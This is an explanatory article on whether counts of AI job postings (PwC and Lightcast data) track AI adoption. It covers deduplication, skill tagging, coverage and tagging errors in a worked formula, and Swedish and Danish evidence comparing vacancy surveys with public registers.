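# Do AI job postings track AI adoption? Vacancy data, measurement changes and the Nordic evidence

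## What does a count of AI job postings measure?

An AI job posting is a job advertisement, usually online, whose text contains at least one term from a list of artificial intelligence skills. Data companies collect millions of advertisements from job boards and employers' websites and use software to count those that mention AI. Economists, consultancies, international organisations and governments use these counts to follow the demand for AI workers. Many also treat a rise in AI postings as a sign that employers are using more AI.

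The Swedish edition of PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) contains an example of that step. PwC, an international accounting and consulting network, found that AI hiring in Sweden had risen sharply, to 3.1% of all job postings in 2025, and described the increase as "indicating increased AI adoption in the workforce". The figures come from advertisements collected by Lightcast, a labour market data company, not from asking Swedish employers whether they use AI.

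PwC's reading is right only if employers that take up AI recruit people for it through advertisements that name the skills, Lightcast finds those advertisements, and its software recognises the terms. Each step must also work equally well in 2024 and 2025, because the conclusion rests on the difference between the two years. A fault at any step can raise the count or hold it down while the use of AI stays the same. Sweden, Denmark and Norway are a good place to look for such faults because researchers have compared their vacancy measures firm by firm.

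### Postings, vacancies, hires and use of AI

A job posting is one advertisement for a job. It may cover several positions or repeat another advertisement. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts a paid post as vacant when the employer is taking active steps to find a candidate outside the enterprise and intends to fill the post immediately or within a specific period. Those steps include advertising online, calling a headhunter, approaching a candidate directly and asking personal contacts, so a post can be officially vacant without being advertised.

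A hire is a person taking up a job, and hires often happen without any recorded vacancy. Workshift reports that Steven Davis and colleagues found that US establishments with no vacancies at the end of a month make more than 40% of all hires in the following month. Some firms also advertise with no job to fill, to collect CVs, and others advertise when they have already picked the candidate. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* distinguishes postings from vacancies, describing postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing by employers looking to fill job vacancies".

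AI adoption is the actual use of AI by firms or workers, and the normal way to measure it is to ask them. The US Census Bureau does this in a large rolling survey of businesses. Liu and Webber (2026) compared its results with Lightcast's job postings for the Federal Reserve Board in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*. In 2025, 5.5% of firms had an AI posting, while 10% of surveyed businesses had used AI. The gap is approximate, because a firm enters Lightcast's data only by advertising and the two percentages therefore describe different populations. A lower share for postings makes sense, since many people work with AI in jobs whose advertisements never mention it. For this reason, Liu and Webber regard a posting that requires AI experience as evidence of particularly intensive use.

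Survey data also have breaks. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, reported use jumped, and the Bureau started a new series.

AI exposure, which press reports often confuse with adoption, is a score for how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a score that the AI company Anthropic built from descriptions of occupational tasks and a sample of real AI usage. Although the score includes usage data, the economists interpret it as an occupation's potential exposure. A high score for copywriters does not show that any particular employer of copywriters has adopted AI. PwC's Swedish document reports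 AI postings and also ranks occupations by exposure, but only the postings could indicate what employers are doing.

### Stock and flow, count and share

A stock is the number of postings or vacancies open at one moment, and a flow is the number that appear over a period. Statistical offices report vacancies as a stock, either on a reference day or averaged over the quarter, while yearly totals of postings are normally flows. Lightcast publishes both. Its "newly posted" count covers advertisements that first appeared in a given month, and its "active" count covers all those live in that month, including older ones.

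A count of postings over a year can appear to contradict a count of vacancies open at one time if readers confuse the two measures. PwC put total Swedish postings at 1,290,874 in 2024. An OECD series in *Infra-Annual Registered Unemployment and Job Vacancies*, published in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows about 147,700 unfilled vacancies in Sweden in January of that year. The first figure is nearly nine times the second, but both could be correct. If every posting stood for one vacancy and stayed open for six weeks, 1.29 million postings a year would keep about 149,000 open at any time. This calculation doesn't test the quality of either source, but it shows that the two figures can be compatible.

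A count of AI postings differs from the AI posting share, which is that count as a percentage of all postings in the same source and period. The share can rise because AI postings increase or because total postings fall. US figures from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, show both effects. At the end of 2025, postings mentioning AI were 134% above their February 2020 level, while postings of all kinds were 6% above. The AI share was at a record 4.2%, although the number of AI postings was still below its early 2022 peak, because total postings had fallen by a larger percentage since then.

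Technology jobs show this more clearly. AI postings there were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while all technology postings were 34% below theirs. The AI share of technology postings therefore rose to roughly 2.2 times its old level (1.45 divided by 0.66), but it would have risen by only 45% if the total had held steady. Someone shown only the share would think that AI recruitment had more than doubled.

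### Why advertisements might reveal adoption

There is still a sensible argument for using job advertisements. A firm that wants to build AI systems, or reorganise work around them, needs people with the right skills and will often have to hire some of them from outside. Its advertisements list those skills and provide a dated, searchable record of its decision. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used such records in a 2022 study of US vacancies. In *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, O'Kane, Lightcast's director of research, points out that postings arrive almost daily while survey results lag by a month or more, that the United States alone produces upwards of 30 million a year, and that each posting can include an employer, an occupation, a place and a set of skills. An analyst who buys a data licence can therefore study AI recruitment in one industry in one region without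 running a survey.

Like O'Kane, Magrini (2025) writes for Lightcast, which sells the data, and this makes the list of weaknesses in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* more persuasive. Employers may not yet know what to ask for, may use buzzwords with no clear meaning, or may consider AI skills too ordinary to mention. They may also retrain the staff they have and post nothing at all. The New York Fed's business surveys, which Liberty Street Economics cites, indicate that firms intend to bring AI in mainly by retraining, with limited effects on hiring. If AI skills do become too ordinary to mention, the count could fall just as adoption becomes widespread.

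### How an advertisement becomes a number

PwC relies on Lightcast, which documents its procedure in some detail. Lightcast's programs first copy advertisements from job boards and company websites, returning for up to 14 days to pick up late ones. Lightcast counts more than 220,000 current and historical sources. Its data exclude jobs advertised only outside those sources.

Online postings miss some kinds of jobs more than others. O'Kane notes that information technology employers nearly always advertise online, while a shop may put a sign in the window. The economist Marissa Hashizume measured the effect for the United States by comparing 11.5 million expired postings from the National Labor Exchange, a national job bank, with 183.8 million job changes that workers reported in 2025. For most of the 22 occupational groups, the share of postings was within two percentage points of the share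 of job changes, according to LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*. Construction made up 6% of job changes and 2% of postings. Computing and mathematical occupations made up 4% of job changes and 7% of postings, mostly because employers advertise one remote job in many states at once. AI jobs are common in computing, so postings data probably overrepresent them. However, Hashizume's postings come from a different source than Lightcast's, and the study covers no Nordic country.

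Lightcast then removes duplicates, which account for up to 80% of the advertisements it collects. Its collecting programs skip anything they have already copied from the same site. Software then compares fields such as job title, company and location across sites, and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. In Lightcast's example, an advertisement that Google ran every day for a year on different sites would count as six postings.

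Because such a rule compares locations, an employer that advertises one remote job in ten cities can generate ten postings. A hospital that recruits two nurses to identical posts in the same month may generate only one. The total is also sensitive to how strictly the software matches advertisements. If it discards 80% of 1,000 collected advertisements, 200 postings remain. If it discards 78%, 220 remain, which is 10% more with no change in hiring. Indeed also removes duplicates, but Indeed Hiring Lab explains that it does so for the job seeker's experience, not to count available jobs accurately.

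Lightcast also deletes spam, pyramid schemes and similar material, usually about 1% of the data each month. It treats a posting as expired when the page disappears or is marked closed. Otherwise, the posting expires when it reaches an age limit. The version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* online in May 2026 gave a limit of 60 days for a single advertisement. By December 2026 the documented limit was 120 days. A longer limit raises the number of active postings, because old advertisements are counted for longer, but does not affect the number of new postings.

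The next step is skill tagging. Software strips out punctuation, breaks the advertisement into words and looks for sequences that match a skill's name or one of its aliases, abbreviations or old names. It uses the surrounding words to resolve ambiguities, so "AWS" can be tagged as Amazon Web Services in one advertisement and the American Welding Society in another. Each match gets a confidence score, and Lightcast keeps those above a threshold. The average posting ends up with 13 skills.

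The last step is to flag the AI jobs. Lightcast lists over 350 AI skills in nine clusters, and Magrini confirms that an advertisement needs only one of them to count as an AI job. An office job with twelve ordinary requirements and one listed AI skill therefore counts as much as a job in a machine learning laboratory. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, a chart reproduced from Stanford University's annual AI Index, uses the same rule. Lightcast revises the list every year, and it includes non-technical areas such as AI ethics and governance. In the Swedish data, PwC found that most AI postings ask only for AI literacy or applied skills.

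Tagging software can miss an AI job if the employer described it in unfamiliar words or in a language the software handles poorly. It can also flag a job unrelated to AI. When Indeed Hiring Lab counted job titles containing "AI" in several countries, it had to leave out Italy because "ai" is an ordinary Italian word meaning "to the" or "at the".

An advertisement can also mention AI when the job does not involve it. Indeed Hiring Lab examined several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained any of 591 AI keywords and sorted them by the words around the mention. About 52% concerned building AI or working with it directly. About a quarter had no clear theme, for instance because the company only called itself "AI-first". Nearly 14% described AI tools that the employer uses in recruitment, and in food preparation jobs 95% of the mentions were of this kind. The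 percentages are approximate because a statistical model assigned each posting to a single category. Lightcast's context check may screen out some of the mentions that a keyword search would count.

Job postings that mention AI only because the employer uses it in recruitment complicate the use of postings as evidence of adoption. If a restaurant screens applicants with a chatbot but is not looking for AI skills, flagging its advertisement is a mistake when the aim is to measure demand for those skills, even though the restaurant does use AI. O'Kane reports a partial remedy for hype, in which the list of AI terms is divided into generic and specific terms and a posting must contain at least one specific term to be counted. This makes the count stricter about skills but also excludes some employers that do use AI.

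Every four weeks, Lightcast reprocesses its entire stock of advertisements with the latest version of its software and publishes the result. When it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, the software also identified that skill in advertisements from earlier years. A figure for 2022 therefore depends on the data version (the state of the dataset at a given release), and two analysts who download the same year on different dates can get different results. Lightcast records the changes in public logs.

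### What each source counts

Indeed counts the advertisements visible on its own site, including many copied from employers' pages, and drops those it judges to be of low quality. Indeed Hiring Lab publishes an index of the percentage change since 1 February 2020 rather than the total itself, with one version for all postings and another for those no more than seven days old. In November 2024 it changed the seasonal adjustment and revised past figures. The separate Indeed AI Tracker gives the percentage of postings that contain an AI keyword, averaged over seven days. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found a strong correlation between total postings and public vacancy data, but acknowledged that it observes only jobs advertised digitally. This is good evidence that total postings follow the labour market, but not that the small share mentioning AI does.

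LinkUp is narrower because it collects openings only from employers' own websites, which it does every day. S&P Global, which builds stock market indices from the data, reports more than 3.9 million jobs from over 50,000 companies. LinkUp now says it has indexed over 67,000 companies since 2007. Leaving out job boards avoids much of the duplication problem but excludes employers that have no careers page.

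OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, uses advertisements from the job search site Adzuna, and its numbers measure something quite different from Lightcast's. According to the methodological note *Adzuna data*, the analysis covers only IT occupations, so it excludes a marketing job that requires ChatGPT. It covers 16 countries, none of them Nordic. Software reduces each advertisement to at most ten Wikipedia concepts, ranked by relevance. This can drop a passing mention of AI in a long text, which Lightcast's rule would count. A three-month moving average then smooths the series.

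Public registers hold the vacancies that employers file with a national employment service. Sweden's register is Platsbanken, run by the public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen. Until 2007 Swedish law required employers to report vacancies to it, but now only state employers must. Svensson (2024), in *Möjligheter och begränsningar med Historiska annonser*, a report for Arbetsförmedlingen, estimates that Platsbanken has at most 60% of all advertisements and that about a fifth of all recruitments appear there. The second estimate relies on press articles for the claim that employers advertise only 25–30% of jobs, so it is a rough order of magnitude. Eurostat warns that registers in general can have "heavy undercoverage and/or double counting" where the authorities fail to remove filled vacancies.

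In a vacancy survey, a statistical office asks a sample of employers how many vacancies they have on a given day. Of these sources, it comes closest to the official definition, because employers can include jobs they never advertised. It contains no advertisement text, however, so it can't be used to calculate an AI share. Here it serves as a check on totals. For Sweden, Statistics Sweden's *Job openings and recruitment needs, 4th quarter 2024* advises caution in comparisons over time after the survey was redesigned that year.

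### How the count can move when demand does not

A small formula puts these effects together. Let V be the number of real vacancies and a the true AI share, meaning the fraction of vacancies that call for AI skills. Coverage is the fraction of real vacancies that a source captures, and it may differ between AI vacancies (c_A) and all others (c_N). Let t be the chance that the software tags a captured AI posting correctly, and f the chance that it flags some other posting by mistake. Then:

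AI count = V × [a·c_A·t + (1 − a)·c_N·f]

All postings = V × [a·c_A + (1 − a)·c_N]

The first term in the AI count is real AI jobs that the provider found and recognised, and the second is other jobs wrongly counted as AI jobs. The AI posting share is the first line divided by the second line. If coverage means the average number of counted postings per vacancy, it also accounts for duplicates and can exceed 1.

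In an invented example, a country has 100,000 vacancies, of which 2% are AI vacancies. The provider captures half of each kind, recognises 80% of the AI postings it captures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore tags 800 of the 1,000 AI postings it captures and 245 of the 49,000 others. The published count is 1,045 out of 50,000 postings, a share of 2.09%, and nearly a quarter of the postings counted as AI jobs are errors. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

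| What changes | AI postings | All postings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,045 | 50,000 | 2.09% |
| Coverage of all vacancies rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1,254 | 60,000 | 2.09% |
| False flags (f) rise from 0.5% to 1% | 1,290 | 50,000 | 2.58% |
| Coverage of AI vacancies alone rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,365 | 50,400 | 2.71% |
| Correct tags (t) rise from 80% to 90% | 1,145 | 50,000 | 2.29% |
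| 20,000 non-AI vacancies disappear | 995 | 40,000 | 2.49% |
| The true AI share doubles to 4% | 1,840 | 50,000 | 3.68% |

If a provider adds sources that expand its coverage evenly by 20%, the count of AI postings rises by 20% but their share does not change. This is a good reason to prefer shares, since such additions are common. When Lightcast added national-level postings in February 2025, its count of Danish postings for 2024 rose by an estimated 44%, according to its *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst*. An analyst who compared an old Danish count with a new one would have seen an apparent boom. Lightcast reports that the rankings of occupations and skills stayed the same or similar, which suggests a fairly even change but does not establish that AI postings rose in exact proportion.

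Dividing by the total doesn't correct for uneven changes in coverage. Coverage affects the share only through the ratio of c_A to c_N, and the American figures above suggest how far that ratio can be from 1. Computing jobs made up 7% of postings and 4% of job changes, so their coverage was about 1.75 times the average. If AI vacancies had that advantage over the others in the example, the provider would publish a share of 3.24% when the true share was 2%. A constant advantage distorts the level of the share but has little effect on the trend. The trend is distorted when a provider adds or drops a batch of technology job boards and the ratio shifts between two years.

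Tagging errors also affect the share. When coverage is the same for AI and non-AI vacancies, the published share is a·t + (1 − a)·f. Nearly all vacancies are non-AI, so each extra false flag per hundred of them adds almost a full percentage point to the AI share. In the example, raising f by half a point raises the published share more than twice as much as raising t by ten points. These error rates can change when a provider replaces its tagging software. In November 2025, Lightcast introduced a new skills model for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch and told customers to expect shifts in tagging. That update did not include any Nordic language.

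In the row where ordinary vacancies fall, employers want as many AI workers as before, yet the AI share of postings climbs from 2.09% to 2.49%. This rise is not caused by measurement error. The number of AI postings falls slightly, because there are fewer ordinary advertisements to flag by mistake, but total postings fall by more. The same mechanism is behind the US technology figures. When true demand for AI workers doubles, the published share rises by only 76%, because the false flags do not double with it.

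Suppose the measured share in this invented country rises from 2.09% to 3.1%, the level PwC published for Sweden in 2025. An increase in the real AI share of vacancies from 2% to about 3.3% would produce this rise. With demand unchanged, so would an increase in false flags from 0.5% to about 1.5%, or an increase in the coverage of AI vacancies from 0.5 to about 0.83. The number of AI postings is between 1,550 and 1,570 in all three cases, and the total number of postings differs by little more than 1%, so the published figures don't show which change occurred. Someone who knew t and f could narrow down the cause, but most vendors do not publish their error rates, according to Workshift.

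## Do vacancy measures in the Nordic countries agree with one another?

When a vacancy count has no published error rate, the obvious way to check it is to compare it with a count from an independent source. Sweden and Denmark each have two sources, the vacancy survey and the public register. Both record the employer, so researchers can compare their figures for the same firm. National totals from different sources usually rise and fall together, but the figures for individual firms rarely match.

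### The same firms in the survey and the register

Hansen and Sievertsen (2016), in *Measuring Vacancies*, matched survey and register data on vacancies firm by firm, for Sweden from 2001 to 2012 and for Denmark from 2010 to 2012. The survey figure is the number of vacancies an employer reported for one Wednesday in the middle of the month. The register figure is the number of positions the employer was advertising through the public employment service that day. For Denmark they knew only the quarter in which a workplace answered, so they compared its answer with its average number of register vacancies over that quarter.

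The surveys cover individual workplaces, while the Swedish register usually identifies only the firm. Hansen and Sievertsen therefore kept only firms with a single workplace, which left 487,667 of 852,156 Swedish observations and 41,731 of 63,722 Danish ones. Each observation is one firm in one survey round.

In both countries, the register vacancies of these firms added up to 23% of their survey vacancies. But at the firm level, 61% of the register vacancies in Sweden and 64% in Denmark had no counterpart in the survey, so the register is not simply an incomplete copy of the survey. Hansen and Sievertsen counted the missing vacancies by subtracting each firm's survey vacancies from its register vacancies, so a firm with ten in the register and two in the survey contributed eight.

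The two sources gave the same number of vacancies in roughly 80% of observations, nearly all of which were firms with no vacancies in either source. Where at least one source recorded a vacancy, the numbers matched in only 7% of cases in Sweden and 3% in Denmark.

### How many vacancies the survey leaves out

For every 100 vacancies in the Swedish survey, the register contains 23, of which 14 (61%) are absent from the survey and 9 are in both. Together the two sources contain 114 different vacancies, 91 of them only in the survey. The same calculation for Denmark gives a total of 115.

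Counting every unique vacancy therefore means multiplying the survey total by about 1.14 or 1.15. Hansen and Sievertsen round this to approximately 1.2, which is also near the middle of the range they found over time. Their subtraction method can undercount the vacancies that the survey missed. If a firm has two vacancies in each source, the method treats them as the same two jobs, although they could be four different ones. The method can also overcount missed vacancies, because it treats every register entry as a real vacancy, including advertisements that stay in the register after the employer has filled the job.

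A constant ratio would do little harm, since the survey would always be too low by the same proportion. But the ratio moved between less than 1.1 and more than 1.25. Suppose a country has 125,000 unique vacancies in each of two years. The survey would count 100,000 at a ratio of 1.25 and about 113,600 at 1.10, a rise of nearly 14% with no change in the actual number of vacancies. Because the true extremes lie slightly outside these two values, Hansen and Sievertsen put the possible rise at 15%. That is the worst case, a move from the highest ratio to the lowest, not a typical error from one quarter to the next.

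### Firm size, industry and pay

The table gives register vacancies as a percentage of survey vacancies. The total is 23% in both Sweden and Denmark, but the percentages differ widely between kinds of firm. Hansen and Sievertsen ranked Swedish firms by value added per worker and Danish firms by average salary, so the rows for the four quarters of firms are not strictly comparable between the countries.

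| Firms | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 23% |
| Up to 5 employees | 38% | 13% |
| 6–10 employees | 38% | 21% |
| 11–50 employees | 37% | 45% |
| More than 50 employees | 21% | 19% |
| Lowest quarter by value added or salary | 35% | 82% |
| Second quarter | 36% | 46% |
| Third quarter | 20% | 13% |
| Highest quarter | 17% | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 20% | 10% |
| Construction | 21% | 8% |
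| Finance and business services | 23% | 33% |
| Public and personal services | 24% | 74% |

The gap between register and survey vacancies varies most with pay in Denmark. The firms with the lowest salaries had 82 register vacancies for every 100 in the survey, and those with the highest salaries had 5. The best-paying quarter of Danish firms accounted for 49% of survey vacancies but only 10% of register vacancies, so growth in their vacancies would raise the survey total by a much larger percentage than the register total. The difference would be smaller in Sweden, where the most productive quarter of firms accounted for 29% of survey vacancies and 22% of register vacancies.

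The share of register vacancies missing from the survey also varies, from 58% in Swedish firms with more than 50 employees to 82% in those with up to five. A shift in hiring from one kind of firm to another can therefore change the overall ratio even if every employer's reporting habits stay the same. Hansen and Sievertsen suggest this as a possible reason the ratio changes over time.

### Limits of the match

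The sample does not represent the Swedish or the Danish economy. Hansen and Sievertsen kept only firms with one workplace, which excluded most retail chains, large industrial groups and other employers with several sites. Large firms are still overrepresented because the surveys sample them more heavily. Firms with more than 50 employees make up 17% of the sample in both countries, but 5% of all firms in Sweden and 2% in Denmark. Hansen and Sievertsen say the results may not hold for the whole economy.

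The Swedish register was also incomplete in the early years. In 2001, 32.6% of its entries lacked the firm's identification number, and this share fell to about 1% by 2010. A vacancy without an identification number can't be counted in any firm's total. As fewer entries lacked one, more register vacancies could be matched, which would push the ratio up without any change in the labour market. Hansen and Sievertsen reran the Swedish regressions on the later years alone and got similar results for industry and firm size. Response to the Swedish survey also changed. Answering was voluntary until 2004, and about 30% of employers did not respond. After the survey became compulsory, non-response in the private sector fell to 11%.

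The matching itself is weaker for Denmark. A firm that advertised one job in the register for one month of a quarter has a quarterly average of a third of a vacancy, which cannot equal the whole number it gave in the survey. This probably explains some of the gap between the 3% exact matches in Denmark and the 7% in Sweden.

Hansen and Sievertsen also conclude that the survey misses more vacancies when unemployment is low, but the evidence is weak. In the main Swedish regressions, the link between unemployment and the ratio is statistically significant only after adjustment for firm characteristics, and neither Danish estimate is close to significant. The significant estimate implies that a fall in unemployment from 8% to 6% would raise the average firm's ratio by only about 0.016. If that estimate is right, the survey understates hiring booms, because it misses more vacancies when employers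 have more of them.

The data end in 2012, and the study does not identify AI jobs. None of its eight industry groups isolates information technology.

### Evidence that the totals move together

Several studies compared totals over time and found close agreement. Boman and Åkesson (2021), in *Measuring Labor Demand using Job Ads*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, built a daily index from 6.7 million advertisements that employers placed in Platsbanken, the Swedish register, between 2006 and 2020. For each day, they added up the positions in all advertisements that had been published and had not passed their application deadline. They averaged the index by quarter and compared it with Statistics Sweden's vacancy survey.

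The index accounted for 96% of the variation in the survey over 60 quarters. Two series can correlate strongly just because both grow, so Boman and Åkesson also compared the changes from one quarter to the next. Changes in the index still accounted for 87% of the variation in the survey's changes.

Some of that agreement is seasonal. The index peaked in the first quarter of every year except 2015, the survey follows a similar cycle, and the pattern remains when quarterly changes are compared instead of levels. The two sources also change by different amounts, despite their high correlation. When the index rose by 10,000 vacancies between two quarters, the survey typically rose by about 6,300. After 2014 the index also showed a stronger trend and larger seasonal swings than the survey. Boman and Åkesson suggest that recruitment had moved online, which would mean that the register's coverage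 was rising during those years.

Their result seems hard to reconcile with the figure of 23%, which would make the register about a quarter the size of the survey. The index averaged 78,271 vacancies and the survey 74,830, so the register was slightly larger. Other figures also suggest that the register and the survey are now similar in size. The OECD series in FRED, at about 147,700 in January 2024, is not far below the 169,500 that the new Swedish survey found in the second quarter. In February 2026, employers notified about 104,000 new vacancies, according to a press release by Arbetsförmedlingen (2026), the Swedish employment service. If each stayed open for four weeks, about that many would be open on any one day, compared with the 91,200 advertised openings that the survey counted in the previous quarter.

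Much of the difference probably comes from the sample. Hansen and Sievertsen left out employers with several workplaces, which include many municipalities and public agencies, and state employers must still use the register. Most of the vacancies in their sample come from large private firms, which use the register least. Firms with more than 50 employees account for 89% of the survey vacancies. Missing identification numbers also lowered the register's total in the early years. Nobody has tested how much each of these factors contributes, so the figure of 23% describes the matched firms and should not be applied to Sweden as a whole.

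Svensson estimates that Platsbanken has at most 60% of all Swedish job advertisements, yet Platsbanken alone lists as many vacancies as the survey counts as advertised. If both figures are right, the advertisements on all sites together describe far more vacancies than employers report. Either many positions on Platsbanken and other sites are not real vacancies, or employers leave many vacancies out of the survey, or the 60% estimate is too low. The firm-level match supports the second explanation but cannot rule out the first.

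### Online postings in other countries

Comparisons outside the Nordic countries are closer to what Lightcast and PwC do, because they use advertisements collected from the web. Indeed Hiring Lab compared its postings with official vacancy surveys in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two moved closely together in most of these countries, including when hiring collapsed and recovered during the pandemic.

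The mix of jobs matched less well. Using data for 2018–2022 from eight countries, Indeed's economists found that the site overrepresented construction in every country and underrepresented accommodation and food. Manufacturing, finance and healthcare also tended to be underrepresented. The correlation between an occupation's share of postings and its share of new hires was between 0.72 and 0.86 for most countries, but 0.65 for Italy and 0.53 for Spain, where postings were concentrated in a few occupations such as retail and software development. Many AI postings are for software jobs, so a country's data can match well in total but poorly in the occupations where AI postings are common. Indeed sells job advertising and has an interest in a favourable result, although it published the unfavourable figures as well.

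Researchers with no commercial interest in a job site reached similar conclusions about totals. *Survey vs Scraped Data* (de Pedraza, Visintin and colleagues, 2019) compared vacancies that a web-crawling company collected in the Netherlands between 2007 and 2014 with those of Statistics Netherlands. The two series behaved alike over time, and the researchers concluded that both followed the real number of new vacancies. *Comparing time series characteristics of official and web job vacancy data* tested Italian data for 2013–2018 for cointegration, which means that two series that wander over time stay close to each other in the long run. It found this for the whole economy but not for every sector.

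*How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?* (Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros, 2024), written for the OECD, is the closest thing to a direct check on Lightcast, PwC's source for Sweden. It compares Lightcast's postings for 2019–2022 with figures from statistical offices and labour agencies in ten countries, by region, sector and occupation. The ten include Sweden but not Denmark, Norway or Finland. The abstract reports no results for individual countries, so Sweden's inclusion is not evidence that Lightcast represents it well.

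A companion OECD paper on Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?*, found that Lightcast's postings matched official figures considerably better by region than by sector or occupation. This is a problem for counting AI postings, which cluster by occupation and sector. If the same pattern holds in Sweden, Lightcast could fairly accurately show how vacancies divide between Stockholm and Skåne, but still overrepresent programmers and underrepresent nurses in both. The European benchmark also stops in 2022, before the rise that PwC reports for Sweden.

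Two vacancy measures can agree on totals but disagree about individual firms. If each captures a steady fraction of vacancies, they will rise and fall together even if they seldom record the same vacancy. Errors for individual firms also partly cancel out in the total, for example when one employer forgets to report a vacancy and another leaves an old advertisement online. The totals diverge when the fraction that one source captures changes, as may have happened in Sweden after 2014.

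### Sweden's new vacancy survey

Using the survey as a benchmark also requires its design to stay the same, but Statistics Sweden replaced its vacancy survey with a new one in the second quarter of 2024. The first results, published in *Job openings and recruitment needs, 2nd quarter 2024* (2024), included no annual change because the two designs differed too much.

The definition of a vacancy stayed the same, but Statistics Sweden changed how it collects the figures. Its quality report for the new survey, *Lediga jobb och rekryteringsbehov (LOR)* (2026), lists the main differences. The old survey asked a whole municipality or government agency for its vacancies, while the new one asks each workplace. Large workplaces used to report every month and now report once a quarter. The questions have changed, and so have the methods for handling missing answers and extreme values. Statistics Sweden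 considers the new figures more reliable overall, with less systematic error but more random error.

Statistics Sweden also tried to measure the size of the break, using a method described in *Information om eventuellt tidsseriebrott för antalet lediga jobb* (2024). It added a permanent jump in the second quarter of 2024 to its seasonal adjustment model and estimated the jump's size. Because a few quarters of data can't easily separate such a jump from a real change in hiring, it repeated the estimate as new results came in.

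The first estimate was 35,900 job openings. After the fourth quarter of 2025, it was 23,000, according to the 2026 edition of the note. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and only just, so Statistics Sweden says a break has not been established. Its test is strict because it allows for multiple testing, and it requires the estimate to be 3.70 times its standard error. The latest estimate is 2.41 times its standard error, which would pass an ordinary test of a single date chosen in advance (the threshold is about 2). A real break is therefore quite likely, but its size is very uncertain. The usual 95% range would run from about 4,000 to 42,000 openings.

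A jump of 23,000 would mean that the new design alone raised the survey's figure for the second quarter of 2024 by about 16%, from 146,500 openings to the reported 169,500. That is roughly as much as the largest measurement effect in Hansen and Sievertsen's data. An analyst who compares Lightcast's Swedish totals for 2023 and 2025 with the official series could attribute to the postings a difference that came from the survey.

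Earlier changes were smaller. The quality report for the old survey, *Konjunkturstatistik över vakanser* (2024), records that in 2006 Statistics Sweden switched from surveying individual public workplaces to surveying whole organisations, which may have affected the estimated level of vacancies. In 2021 it adopted a new measure of firm size, which removed about 20% of workplaces from its sampling list. Statistics Sweden compensated for the missing workplaces, and the estimated number of vacancies rose by only about 1%.

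Even within one survey design, small changes are hard to detect. The old survey had a margin of error of 3–4% for the total, but its estimates of annual change were very rarely significant. The new survey found 159,500 openings in the second quarter of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, but that increase is within the margin of uncertainty, according to Statistics Sweden's *Job openings and recruitment needs*. Statistics Sweden also draws a new sample each year, uses it for four quarters and does not correct for workplaces that have opened since. It expects the estimated number of vacancies to fall as the sample ages, all else being equal.

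The new survey does help anyone studying job postings, because it separates advertised openings from the rest. *Job openings and recruitment needs, fourth quarter 2025* (2026) reports 114,700 openings, of which 91,200, or 80%, were advertised. Svensson's figure of 25–30% is a share of all jobs filled, including those that go to a friend of the manager within a day and are hardly ever open when the survey is taken. Under the official definition of a vacancy, advertisements could still in principle cover about four fifths of the Swedish total.

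### Norway and Finland

The firm-by-firm evidence covers only Sweden and Denmark. Norway and Finland are also absent from the OECD's European benchmark and from Indeed's comparison. Norway's labour and welfare agency, Nav, explains in *Om statistikken* that its monthly figures cover vacancies notified to it, both those that arrive during the month and those still open at the end, nationally and by county. Statistics Finland's *Job vacancy survey 2025, 3rd quarter* is part of a quarterly survey with breakdowns by employer type, workplace size, industry and region. Hansen and Sievertsen matched these two types of source, but neither can be used alone to measure how many vacancies it misses.

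Using the Swedish or Danish ratios to fill the gap for Norway would be a mistake. Register vacancies are 23% of survey vacancies overall in both Sweden and Denmark, but in public and personal services they are 24% in one country and 74% in the other. Nothing suggests that Norway would resemble either.

### What carries over to AI postings

The figures of 23%, 61% and 1.2 compare a register with a survey, so they do not apply to Lightcast, which collects advertisements from many websites and may capture a very different fraction of vacancies. But with Lightcast too, the larger of two sources need not contain the smaller one, and coverage depends on the type of employer and can change over time. Under these conditions, the coverage of AI vacancies in the formula for the AI posting share can diverge from the coverage of all other vacancies.

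AI specialists are well paid, and if the firms that recruit them resemble the best-paying quarter of Danish firms, a count from the register would miss most of their vacancies. This is an inference, because Hansen and Sievertsen ranked firms rather than jobs. A web-based count may have the opposite bias, since technology employers nearly always advertise online.

Some Swedish AI counts do come from the register. *AI skills are in demand in an increasing number of professions* (2026), by the Swedish technology industry association TechSverige, uses the employment service's advertisement data. Mentions of AI rose from 625 in 2016 to 8,157 in 2025, and the number of occupations they appeared in rose from 46 to 177. Changing coverage is very unlikely to explain a thirteenfold increase. By Boman and Åkesson's count, employers placed about 1.4 million advertisements in the register in 2016–2017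 and about 1.3 million in 2018–2019, so the total did not surge early in the period. A change of 10 or 20% from one year to the next would be much harder to interpret, especially as more employers' recruitment systems may now send advertisements to the register automatically.

Statistical offices can combine vacancy surveys with online advertisements. For *Vacancies, online observation (occupational classification)*, Statistics Netherlands collects advertisements from websites and weights them to the total in its vacancy survey. The survey determines the total, and the advertisements add detail that the survey lacks, such as occupation. This corrects the number of postings but not necessarily the AI share, because the share does not change if every advertisement gets the same weight.

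A good match on totals is similarly weak evidence about AI postings, because they made up only 3.1% of postings in PwC's Swedish data for 2025. If a provider added new technology job boards and captured twice as many AI postings, its total would rise by only about 3%. The old Swedish survey had a margin of error of 3–4%, so a comparison with it could not have detected the change. If the software doubled the AI count by wrongly tagging existing advertisements as AI jobs, the total would not change.

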